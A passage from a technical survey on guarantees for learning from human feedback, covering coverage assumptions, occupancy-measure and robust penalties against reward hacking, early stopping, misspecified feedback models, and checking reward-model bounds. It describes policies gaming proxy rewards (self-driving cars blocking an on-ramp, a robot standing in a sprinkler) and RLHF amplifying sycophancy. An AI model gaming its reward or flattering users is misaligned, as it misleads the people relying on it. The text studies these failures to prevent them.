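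The assumption that the reference policy produced the data matters in practice, because developers often reuse comparisons of other models' responses. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) construct problems with three actions in which χPO fails when this assumption is broken. The best action makes up more than half of the data, but a poor action appears in a single comparison and the judge happens to prefer it. For $\beta$ up to 1/3 and any sample size of at least two, χPO loses more than 0.15 with probability at least 9.9%. The policy can stay close to the reference policy and still rely on an action that barely appears in the data.

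Their experiments with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models fit this explanation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark for following instructions, χPO had length-adjusted win rates of 11.1% and 13.2% with existing datasets, compared with 18.5% and 22.5% for DPO. When the initial model generated the training responses, χPO scored 42.1% and 44.3%, and DPO scored 40.9% and 44.2%. Even those data did not fully satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because the researchers kept only the best and worst of several responses, as ranked by a reward model.

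Rashidinejad and Tian propose POWER, which favours varied responses and trains the policy against an adversarial reward function that still has to fit the comparisons. Their theorem compares the resulting policy with any policy that the dataset covers, whatever model produced the dataset. POWER protects against rare bad actions that look good, but it can still steer the policy away from good actions that look bad because they are rare in the data. In another three-action problem, the initial policy is already the best, and POWER makes it worse by more than 0.2. To limit such damage, they gradually adjust the labels of rarely compared pairs so that training hardly changes the model's preferences between those responses.

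### Longer tasks

When actions affect what happens next, small changes at each step can add up. Suppose a reference policy for treating diabetes gives a slightly low insulin dose half the time, and a new policy does so 60% of the time. The KL divergence per decision is only 0.02. Over 100 decisions, the new policy typically gives about 60 low doses, while the reference policy has a less than 3% chance of giving at least 60. The patient's blood sugar may therefore reach levels that are rare in the data.

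A penalty on occupancy measures avoids this problem because it compares how often two policies take each action in each state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee for such a penalty. They consider any reward model, learned or hand-written, whose scores correlate with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as optimising this model and getting a lower true return than the reference policy's.

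Let $\rho$ be the correlation, and let $\sigma_{\hat r}$ and $\sigma_{r^*}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. Returns here are averages over the normalised occupancy measure, and $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of $\pi$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Write $g$ for the predicted gain, $\big(\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)/\sigma_{\hat r}$. If $\pi$ never goes where the reference policy never goes, then

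$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{\sigma_{r^*}}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The reward model then equals $\rho$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times an error term uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving to $\pi$ can raise the average of the error term by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Subtracting $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the predicted gain and dividing by $\rho$ gives the bound.

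With a correlation of 0.9 and a predicted gain of one standard deviation, the guaranteed true gain is 0.63 standard deviations if $\chi^2$ is 1 and 0.14 if it is 4. If $\chi^2$ is above 5.3, the bound is negative and the policy might be worse than the reference. Designers can therefore use the theorem to check whether a particular policy is guaranteed to beat the reference, provided they know $\rho$ or a lower limit on it. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for longer tasks, almost all penalties based only on action probabilities fail to give a bound of this kind.

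The occupancy ratio has no simple formula in large environments. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it by training a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. They call the resulting method occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO) and tested it in five settings:

- In traffic control, the reward model measured average speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. Unrestricted optimisation led self-driving cars to block a motorway on-ramp, so that traffic already on the motorway moved faster.
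- In a pandemic simulation, the reward model left out the political cost of lockdowns.
- In glucose control, it put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes could earn reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.
- In RLHF, a small reward model stood in for a larger one, which served as the true reward.

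The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and traffic and glucose are in thousands.

| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancies | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
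| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

RLHF has only one step, so penalising actions is the same as penalising occupancies. The small difference between KL and chi-squared in RLHF is within the variation between runs. In glucose control, the occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic simulation it closed only 11%.

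These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty, which a developer who needs a reward model cannot do.

### Training for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take the same definition further. They consider every true reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the reward model and look for the policy that does best in the worst case. In standard deviations of the true reward, the worst-case gain over the reference policy is

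$$\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The term $g^2$ appears because an adversary can use only part of the policy's departure from the data. The other part produces the predicted gain, and the correlation already determines how that part affects the true reward.

This value is exact, so it is never below the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. For a correlation of 0.9 and a predicted gain of 1, the exact value is 0.9 and the bound is 0.63 when $\chi^2$ is 1, and they are 0.145 and 0.142 when $\chi^2$ is 4. But both become positive when $g^2$ exceeds $(1-\rho^2)\chi^2$, so the new formula guarantees larger improvements only for the same policies. Training with it can still lead to a different policy, because it ranks policies differently.

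In the experiments, max-min training achieved better worst-case returns than ORPO while remaining competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues also tested a version that considers only rewards that are weighted sums of known features. This restriction makes the worst case more realistic and shows which features are responsible for it, but this version did less well when the true reward depended on features missing from training.

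Choosing $\rho$ remains difficult. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each setting and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose, but this procedure doesn't measure the actual correlation. If a policy has a positive predicted gain, its worst-case gain rises with $\rho$, so underestimating the correlation is safe. Overestimating it invalidates the guarantee.

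Estimating the occupancy ratio introduces further error. The researchers prove that this error shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many samples. They found that the original ORPO policies sometimes visited states and actions that the reference policy never did, partly because the discriminator had too little training. More training reduced such visits. The researchers left trajectories with such visits out of their worst-case figures and reported their frequency separately. An adversary could do unlimited damage on those trajectories, so the figures do not describe the full worst case.

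### Stopping early

Designers can also stop optimisation before the policy reaches the reward model's maximum. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a rule for when to stop. They represent a policy's occupancies as the coordinates of a point, and each reward function as the direction in which its return rises fastest. The points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides. An optimiser that follows the reward model moves in a straight line until it meets a side, then has to move along the boundary. Each change of course turns it further from the reward model's direction, and the true return may eventually begin to fall.

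Suppose the true reward's direction is within an angle $\theta$ of the reward model's. Then a step cannot lower the true return if it is within $90^\circ-\theta$ of the reward model's direction. The rule is to stop at the first step for which

$$\frac{\hat J(\pi_{i+1})-\hat J(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\rVert}\;<\;\sin\theta\;\lVert M\hat r\rVert$$

where $M\hat r$ is the part of the reward model that affects the ranking of policies. With $\theta=30^\circ$, optimisation stops when the predicted return rises at less than half the fastest possible rate. This rate only falls along the path of steepest ascent, so the stopping point is also the best one on the path for the worst true reward within the angle.

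Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small simulated environments with random pairs of reward functions. Without the rule, the true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented this every time. However, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. In the other four-fifths of cases, full optimisation would have done no harm, so the rule could only reduce the true return. The losses were smaller when $\theta$ was small.

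If $\theta$ is too low, the rule may stop too late, and the result can be as bad as with no rule. A value that is too high only makes the rule stop sooner than necessary. Calculating occupancies also requires a lot of computation in large environments.

The same paper gives an objective for finding the policy with the best worst case anywhere in the region, not just on the optimiser's path. It subtracts $\tan\theta$ times the length of the part of the occupancy vector at right angles to the reward model. The max-min formula has the same form when $\rho=\cos\theta$, except that it measures distance from the reference policy and gives more weight to actions that are rare in the data. This weighting makes the correlation an average over the data, so labels can help to estimate it. The angle depends just as much on states and actions missing from the data, so early stopping avoids a coverage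 condition only by assuming more about the reward model.

### The limits of a relative guarantee

All of these guarantees compare the learned policy with another policy, such as one that the data cover or the one from which optimisation started. None of them ensures that this other policy is safe.

Suppose the refund assistant's reference policy pays unchecked 99.9% of the time and asks for evidence 0.1% of the time. Always asking now has a coverage coefficient of 1,000 instead of 1.11, so χPO's theorem requires about 900 times as many labels to guarantee the same bound on loss relative to always asking. With fewer labels, designers may only be able to show that the learned policy is nearly as good as paying almost every claim unchecked, which has a normalised regret close to 1. A learned policy that only matched the reference policy would not count as reward hacking under the definition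 by Laidlaw and colleagues, since its true return would be no lower than the reference policy's. If the reference policy never asks for evidence, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem gives no bound against always asking, however many labels there are.

A KL penalty also makes it impossible to guarantee zero harm if the reference policy can give harmful responses. The best penalised policy gives each response at least $e^{-R/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy, so every response that the reference policy can give remains possible. When the reference policy is a language model, these normally include harmful responses, because a language model normally gives some probability to every sequence of tokens.

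For example, with the original refund data, a perfect reward model and $\beta=0.1$, the KL-penalised assistant still pays unchecked about once in 20 million requests, or about once every 20 days for a service with a million requests a day. The mixed penalty also keeps every response possible, because part of it is a KL penalty, and under it the same service would pay unchecked about once a week.

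Under the KL penalty, lowering $\beta$ to 0.05 would make these payments far rarer, at about two in a trillion requests. But it would also allow a response's probability to increase by a factor of up to 485 million, instead of 22,000, so a rare response that the reward model overrates could become common. A pure chi-squared penalty can remove a response completely, but only if the reward model scores it low enough. To exclude a harmful response whatever its score, developers need a separate restriction, such as an output filter, and the guarantee then depends on how reliably the filter detects harmful responses.

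## When the assumed model of human feedback is wrong

Most of the guarantees so far assume that designers know how a person's judgements depend on the true reward, usually through the Bradley-Terry model. Misspecification means that this assumption is false. As labels accumulate, maximum likelihood still settles on a reward function, the one that matches the judges' choices as closely as the assumed model allows. Call it $r_\infty$. The reward model's error then has two parts:

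$$\hat r-r^*=\underbrace{(\hat r-r_\infty)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(r_\infty-r^*)}_{\text{misspecification error}}$$

The sampling error usually shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The misspecification error does not depend on $n$, so more labels of the same kind do not reduce it.

### More labels, same mistake

Suppose 5% of refund requests come with a forged receipt. The true reward is 1 for refusing such a request and 0 for paying it, but the judges don't notice the forgeries. They prefer payment 62% of the time, as if its reward were higher by 0.5. The table shows the fitted reward for paying minus the fitted reward for refusing. The true difference is −1.

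| Comparisons on forged receipts | Range of the fitted difference, 95% of the time | Chance that paying scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.46 to 0.54 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.496 to 0.504 | Almost 100% |

The extra labels narrow the range around the wrong value. If the assistant handles every other request perfectly and all requests have the same reward range, its normalised regret is 0.05. Labels from these judges therefore cannot guarantee a regret of at most 0.01. Better coverage would not help, because the data may already contain equal numbers of both responses.

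Random errors by judges can change which policy looks better. If judges follow the Bradley-Terry model except in 2% of comparisons, where they choose at random, the fitted rewards show a true difference of 1 as 0.98 but a difference of 10 as only 4.6, because the random choices pull near-certain preferences towards an even split. Suppose one policy falls short of the best response by 1 on every request, and another falls short by 10 on one request in eight. The second loses more on average, 1.25 against 1, but the fitted rewards put its loss at 0.57 and the first policy's at 0.98.

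With other kinds of feedback, such errors can do less harm. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) covers agents that learn from written comments and use a language model to check hypotheses against them. If the language model's errors average out, they do not change the agent's regret bound. A systematic error of up to $\Delta$ in the loss it assigns to hypotheses adds a term of order $\sqrt\Delta$ to the bound.

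Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's false belief, is a real case of shared bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from judges who favour agreement, through the reward model, to the trained policy. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's responses that agree with a false belief. If optimisation uses a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$, the share changes by exactly

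$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\eta \hat r}$ over agreeing responses, $m_0$ is its average over the others, and $Z$ is its average over all responses. For example, suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time and agreement always scores 0.5 higher. The share rises to 29% at $\eta=1$ and to 97% at $\eta=10$. If the reference policy never agrees, $p$ is zero and nothing changes.

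Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They also derived a penalty on agreement that stops the share from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible. Designers can use this penalty only against a bias they have already identified and can detect in a response.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

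Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what a person does, so it needs a model of how people act on their preferences. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who had no real chance to assess the cheaper of two packages. A learner that overlooks this concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, a mistake about which options were available pushes the learner towards the opposite of the true reward. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that when the learner knew which kind of irrationality it faced, the differences between kinds mattered far less than the harm done by wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.

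Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask which errors a learner can tolerate. Let $f$ be the assumed model of the demonstrator and $g$ the demonstrator's actual behaviour. Each turns a reward function into a policy. The learner observes $g(r^*)$ and returns some reward $r_h$ for which $f(r_h)=g(r^*)$. For a distance $d$ between reward functions, $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$, to within $\lambda$, if four conditions hold:

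- Whenever $f(r_1)=g(r_2)$, the distance $d(r_1,r_2)$ is at most $\lambda$.
- Whenever $f(r_1)=f(r_2)$, the distance $d(r_1,r_2)$ is at most $\lambda$.
- Every policy that $g$ can produce is one that $f$ can also produce.
- $f$ and $g$ differ.

The first condition is the guarantee itself. The second excludes any model that would fail even if it described the demonstrator correctly, and that succeeds only because the demonstrator happens to deviate from it in ways that offset its faults. The third ensures that some reward always fits the demonstrator's behaviour.

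Suppose that any two rewards for which $f$ gives the same policy are at distance zero. This holds for the Boltzmann-rational model under the STARC distance, where a small distance limits regret. Under this assumption, $f$ is robust to $g$ exactly when $g(r)=f(t(r))$ for some function $t$ that never moves a reward further than $\lambda$. In other words, the demonstrator must act exactly as the assumed model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward. The condition is sufficient because if $f(r_1)=g(r_2)=f(t(r_2))$, then $r_1$ is at distance zero from $t(r_2)$, which is within $\lambda$ of $r_2$, so the triangle inequality gives $d(r_1,r_2)\le\lambda$.

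The theorem tolerates any error in $\beta$, the parameter for how consistent the demonstrator is. A refund clerk with $\beta=2$ asks for evidence 67% of the time, refuses 24% and pays unchecked 9%. A learner that assumes $\beta=1$ infers reward gaps twice their true size, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also by Skalse and Abate, proves that an error in $\beta$ is the only error the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates if the learned reward must rank all policies correctly and the true reward could be any function. If a demonstrator is more consistent in some states than in others, no single scaling corrects the learned reward. Optimal behaviour leaves the ranking ambiguous even without misspecification, so the model of a perfectly optimal demonstrator tolerates no misspecification once $\lambda$ is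 small enough, except with one state and two actions.

### Small errors in the discount rate or the dynamics

Let $f_\gamma$ be a behavioural model whose output does not change under potential shaping with discount rate $\gamma$, as is true of the standard models. Skalse and Abate prove that if $\gamma_1\ne\gamma_2$ and there is at least one state where the choice of action affects what happens next, then $f_{\gamma_1}$ is not robust to misspecification with $f_{\gamma_2}$ for any $\lambda<0.5$. This holds whichever discount rate the STARC distance uses, and however close $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are. A distance of 0.5 is large, since it is the distance from any informative reward to one under which all policies are equally good.

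In their example, an agent can go from the first of three states to the last either directly or through the middle one. Suppose the direct route earns a reward of 1, while the detour earns −90 at the first step and 100 at the second. The designers discount at 0.92 and assume that the demonstrator does too, but the demonstrator is slightly less patient, with a discount of 0.90. The detour is worth $-90+0.92\times100=2$ to the designers, so they should prefer it. But it is worth 0 to the demonstrator, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with $\beta=1$ takes the direct route 73% of the time. The learner therefore concludes that the direct route is better by 1, and optimising the learned reward gives the worst policy, with a normalised regret of 1.

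If the two rates were 0.001 apart, the detour's payoff would have to exceed 1,000 to cause the same reversal. The theorem permits payoffs that large because it places no limit on the rewards. If no reward could be larger than 10, a gap of 0.02 between the rates would change the detour's value by at most 0.2, which could cause a reversal only if the detour and the alternative differed in value by less than 0.2.

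A second theorem gives the same result for the transition function. If $S'$-redistribution does not affect the model, any difference between the assumed and actual dynamics, even for one action in one state, rules out robustness for every $\lambda<0.5$. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid where the floor may be slippery. If it is, an agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability.

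Suppose a demonstrator on the slippery floor usually chooses "right", and the learner believes the floor is firm. The learner infers that a straight step right is good, but has no evidence about diagonal steps, which it treats as impossible. A reward of 1 for a step straight right and −2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward steps, fits the behaviour. On the real floor, this reward makes "right" worth −1 on average and "left" worth 1, so an optimiser trained there goes left. This failure depends on how the learner fills in the unknown values, whereas in the discount example every reward that fits the behaviour leads to the wrong route.

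Even a general guarantee that the model is nearly right does not help. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model is robust, for any $\lambda<1$, to all small changes in the demonstrator's policy, because opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. If the three refund rewards were 0.01, 0.005 and 0, a clerk with $\beta=1$ would choose each action about a third of the time, and reversing the rewards would change no probability by more than 0.34 percentage points. Requiring larger rewards does not solve this as long as the class contains every reward function of some fixed size, since most of that size can come from shaping, which does not affect behaviour.

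### Conditions under which small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They too first prove that a tiny bias in the demonstrator's behaviour can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. However, the bias in their proof affects exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset, and real people are unlikely to err that way.

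Their positive theorem describes the reward by parameters $\theta$. It assumes that the data determine $\theta$ uniquely and that both the true policy $\pi^*$ (here the demonstrator's) and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ are strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of $\theta$, curves downwards at a rate of at least $c>0$. Then the inferred parameters $\tilde\theta$ satisfy

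$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

where the states $s$ are those that the demonstrator visits. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The divergence is in turn at most proportional to the error in the discount rate, though the constant can be large. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and rates of 0.92 and 0.90, the limit on the divergence is 20, which is too high to be informative.

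Hong and colleagues also tested the relationship in small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They modeled human play using data from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. As the assumed model moved closer to this human model, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily.

The two papers are compatible because strong log-concavity implies that no two parameter settings produce the same behaviour, which rules out the hidden shaping terms used in the negative theorems. The experiments each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so such terms were unlikely to arise. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that distance between parameters predicts regret poorly. They agree that restricting rewards to a narrower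 class might avoid some of their negative results, but designers would then need to know that the true reward is in that class.

### Two possible rewards and a rare set of hard cases

In the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) considers feedback that barely distinguishes two possible true rewards. The rewards differ only on a share $\alpha$ of contexts, called hard contexts. Suppose there are two actions, and the rewards favour opposite actions on hard contexts by equal amounts. Let $v$ be the average loss from following the best policy for the wrong reward. On a hard context, judges prefer the first action with probability $\tfrac12+b$ under one reward and $\tfrac12-b$ under the other. On all other contexts, their labels are coin flips.

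For any learner that sees $n$ random contexts and may request a label for each, the expected loss under at least one of the two rewards is at least

$$\frac v4\,e^{-n\,\alpha\,I(b)},\qquad I(b)=4b\,\operatorname{artanh}(2b)$$

$I(b)$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions of a label on a hard context. Since only a share $\alpha$ of contexts is hard, $n$ contexts provide at most $n\alpha I(b)$ of evidence. By a standard inequality, any test then confuses the two rewards with an average probability of at least $\tfrac14e^{-n\alpha I(b)}$, and each confusion causes a loss of $v$.

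With $\alpha=0.01$ and $b=0.05$, the bound is 25% of $v$ before any labels, 9% after 5,000 contexts and 0.2% after 25,000. Gaikwad assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so $v$ is at most $\alpha$. The bound is therefore at most 0.0025 here, even before any labels, and does not conflict with a regret limit of 0.1. The bound matters when the limit is very strict, or when hard contexts have much higher stakes than others.

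The paper's wording and its proof describe different problems. In the wording, judges favour the truly better action with probability $\tfrac12+b$ under one reward and $\tfrac12-b$ under the other. Since the better action also switches between the two rewards, the labels would have the same distribution under both. No number of labels could separate the rewards, so the loss under one of them would always be at least $v/2$. The proof needs the version above, in which judges slightly favour the better action in both cases. The exponential bound therefore applies to weak but honest feedback, which is a source of sampling error. The forged receipts correspond to the paper's literal wording.

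### An oracle for the hard cases

Gaikwad's upper bound assumes an oracle that says whether a context is hard. The learner skips contexts until the oracle flags one, requests a label, and after $T$ labels follows the majority. The majority is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2Tb^2}$, so the expected number of contexts that suffices for a loss of at most $t$ is

$$\frac{1}{2\,\alpha\,b^2}\,\log\frac vt$$

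For small $b$, this depends on $\alpha$ and $b$ in the same way as the lower bound. To reduce the loss to a tenth of $v$ in the same example, the procedure needs about 460 labels from 46,000 contexts, while the lower bound is 4,600 contexts.

The lower bound also applies to learners who already know which contexts are hard, so it does not prove that an oracle is necessary. The oracle helps by letting judges label 460 contexts instead of all 46,000. Without it, a learner that took a majority over all labels would need about 4.6 million labels, because the coin-flip labels would obscure the informative ones.

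False alarms weaken this advantage. Suppose a detector flags 90% of hard contexts and 5% of the others. Then only 15% of flagged contexts are hard, and a majority vote over all flagged labels needs about 19,000 labels for the same guarantee. Gaikwad's formula for imperfect detectors depends only on the detection rate, here 90%, as if the learner could recognise and discard false alarms.

A realistic detector would also need information that the original labels may not contain. Gaikwad suggests looking for contexts where a preference model predicts audit labels badly, or where two models trained on different views of the data disagree. Neither method would find the forged receipts if all the labels came from the same judges, because the models' predictions would match each other and the judges' labels. An auditor could find them by contacting the shop named on each receipt. The paper proposes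 synthetic experiments on such detectors but reports no results.

After finding the hard cases, designers must also send them to better judges if the ordinary judges misjudge them. If experts who recognise forgeries follow the Bradley-Terry model, they prefer refusal 73% of the time. At that rate, about 65 expert labels bring the chance of choosing the wrong action below one in a thousand, provided the same action is right for all forged receipts.

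### A separate term in the guarantee

Let $\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}$ limit the root-mean-square sampling error under the data distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, and let $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ limit the root-mean-square misspecification error. The total is at most their sum, so the earlier one-step bound becomes

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sqrt{C(\pi^*)+C(\hat\pi)}\;\big(\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}+\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

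Suppose every request in the shop has two equally common responses, so that the square root is at most 2. The judges' error on forged receipts gives an $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ of 0.17. Reducing $\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}$ from 0.05 to 0.005 takes about a hundred times as many labels but lowers the bound only from 0.44 to 0.35. If designers know that the judges are unreliable on at most 5% of requests, and mistakes there do not affect the reward model elsewhere, they can prove a bound for the other requests and add a simpler term, 0.05, to cover total loss on the unreliable ones.

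*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives a bound with this structure for agents that observe rewards directly. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, an error of $\zeta$ in the function class adds $\eta H^3T\zeta^2$ to the total loss, so the average loss per episode includes $\eta H^3\zeta^2$ however long learning continues. This term covers a failure of realizability, and the paper leaves preference feedback to future work.

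Pessimistic methods must also include $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ in their allowance for error. On the forged receipts alone, the root-mean-square error is 0.75. A pessimistic optimiser that allows for this much error pays 68% of the claims. If its allowance covers only sampling error, more labels shrink the allowance and make the policy worse. Once the allowance falls below 0.35, the optimiser pays every forged claim.

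## Checking whether a trained reward model meets the bound

After training, a developer can check the bound term by term for the policy $\hat\pi$ that the optimiser returned. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so the check is easiest against a named comparator. Let $\omega$ be the comparator's predicted return minus that of $\hat\pi$. The one-step bound becomes

$$J(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\omega+\sqrt{C(\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}})+C(\hat\pi)}\;\big(\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}+\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\big)$$

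| Term | What a developer can do |
|---|---|
| Predicted shortfall, $\omega$ | Measure it on fresh prompts |
| Coverage coefficients | Estimate each one from the policy's own responses, once the policy exists |
| Sampling error, $\varepsilon_{\text{sample}}$ | Estimate it from repeated labels, or assume realizability and derive it from the number of labels |
| Misspecification error, $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ | Assume a limit, or estimate one where an audit can find the right answer |
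| Range of true returns, $G$, for normalising the loss | Assume a value, or bound it if the reward model's largest error has a known limit |

### Predicted return and the number of prompts

To measure a predicted return, the developer draws $n$ fresh prompts, generates $K$ responses to each, and averages the reward model's scores. For scores between 0 and 1, Tang and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ this average is wrong by at most

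$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}$$

The first term comes from the choice of prompts and the second from the choice of responses. At $\delta=0.05$, about 22,000 prompts reduce the prompt term to 0.01. The table shows how many prompts are needed to reduce the sum of both terms to 0.01.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88,000 | 88,000 |
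| 4 | 49,000 | 197,000 |
| 16 | 34,000 | 548,000 |
| Unlimited | 22,000 | Unlimited |

Sampling more responses per prompt cannot make up for having too few prompts, because $K$ doesn't appear in the first term. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, and every response scores 1 on an easy prompt and 0 on a hard one. A hundred responses to each of 100 prompts give 10,000 scores, but only 100 of them are independent, so the standard error is 0.05. One response to each of 10,000 prompts reduces it to 0.005.

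The first row of the table overstates how many prompts are needed. With one response per prompt, all the scores are independent, and applying Hoeffding's inequality (the tool behind both terms) to them directly gives about 18,000 prompts. Choosing the best of 20 saved checkpoints on the same test data raises the number. The prompt term alone then requires about 40,000 prompts under the version of the bound that accounts for this choice.

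If every response costs the same, the bound is lowest with one response per prompt. But a language model has to process a prompt before it can respond, and it can reuse that work for further responses. Let $c_p$ be the cost of processing a prompt and $c_r$ the cost of generating a response. Tang and colleagues show that the best allocation is

$$K=\max\left\{1,\left(\frac{c_p}{c_r}\right)^{2/3}\right\}$$

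If processing a long document costs eight times as much as writing a short answer, the developer should generate four answers per document. A more refined rule also uses the variance of scores between responses to the same prompt, $\sigma_r^2$, and the variance of average scores between prompts, $\sigma_p^2$. If $c_p$ is the cost of processing a prompt and $c_r$ the cost of writing a response, the best number of responses per prompt, $K$, is about $\sqrt{c_p\sigma_r^2/(c_r\sigma_p^2)}$, or 1 if that is larger. When all responses to a prompt score nearly the same, a second response is wasted. The paper gives no such formula for dividing money between test prompts and human labels.

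Some developers report the return minus a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. To keep rare responses from dominating the estimate, training code often clips the logarithm of the probability ratio to the range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. Clipping multiplies the error bound by $1+2\beta\tau$, so $\beta=0.05$ and $\tau=10$ double the bound and quadruple the number of prompts needed. Clipping also adds a bias that more prompts don't remove. Tang and colleagues balance the error bound against this bias by choosing $\tau$ so that the clipped share of responses is twice the sum in the formula above. That share is about 6% for 10,000 prompts with one response each, and 0.6% for a million.

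All of these tests measure the reward model's predictions, so a policy that exploits the model's errors will also have a high predicted return, even when tested on 22,000 prompts.

### Coverage after optimisation

The coverage coefficient of $\hat\pi$ depends on what the optimiser did, so developers have to compute it after optimisation and again after any further training. For a language model, the developer samples responses from $\hat\pi$, divides each response's probability under $\hat\pi$ by its probability under the policy that produced the data, and averages these ratios. If several models produced the data, the denominator is the weighted average of their probabilities, and the developer needs access to all of them. Clipped ratios can't be used, because clipping removes the large values that affect the average most.

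Rare responses can ruin the estimate. Suppose $\hat\pi$ gives a certain response with probability 0.001, and the data policy gave it with probability one in a billion. The ratio is a million, and this response alone adds 1,000 to the coefficient. But a sample of 1,000 responses misses it 37% of the time, and the estimate may then be close to 1. The number of draws needed to see it at least once with 95% probability is

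$$n=\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-0.001)}\approx 3{,}000$$

For a response with a probability of one in a million, the number of draws needed is about 3 million. Seeing the response once gives a poor estimate of how often it occurs. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true frequency takes about 100 appearances, which requires about 100,000 draws if the probability is 0.001.

A limit on the ratio solves this problem. The mixed KL and chi-squared penalty keeps the ratio below 21 when scores range from 0 to 1 and $\beta=0.05$. If the trained policy stays within that limit, then by Hoeffding's inequality about 800 draws are enough to estimate the coefficient to within 1, with 95% confidence. With the KL penalty alone, the ratio can reach 485 million, and the same calculation gives about $4\times10^{17}$ draws, which is too many to check the result in practice.

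The ratio must also account for any change in the mix of prompts. A shop can count domestic and foreign requests, but nobody knows the probability of each prompt. A developer could train a discriminator to estimate the ratio, as Laidlaw and colleagues did for occupancy measures, but this would add another source of error.

Developers may be able to preview the policy before they pay for the optimisation. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, combine policies that earlier training runs produced from the same reference policy with other rewards. Because the best KL-penalised policy depends exponentially on the reward, a new reward that is a weighted sum of the old ones, with weights $\alpha_k$, has the best policy

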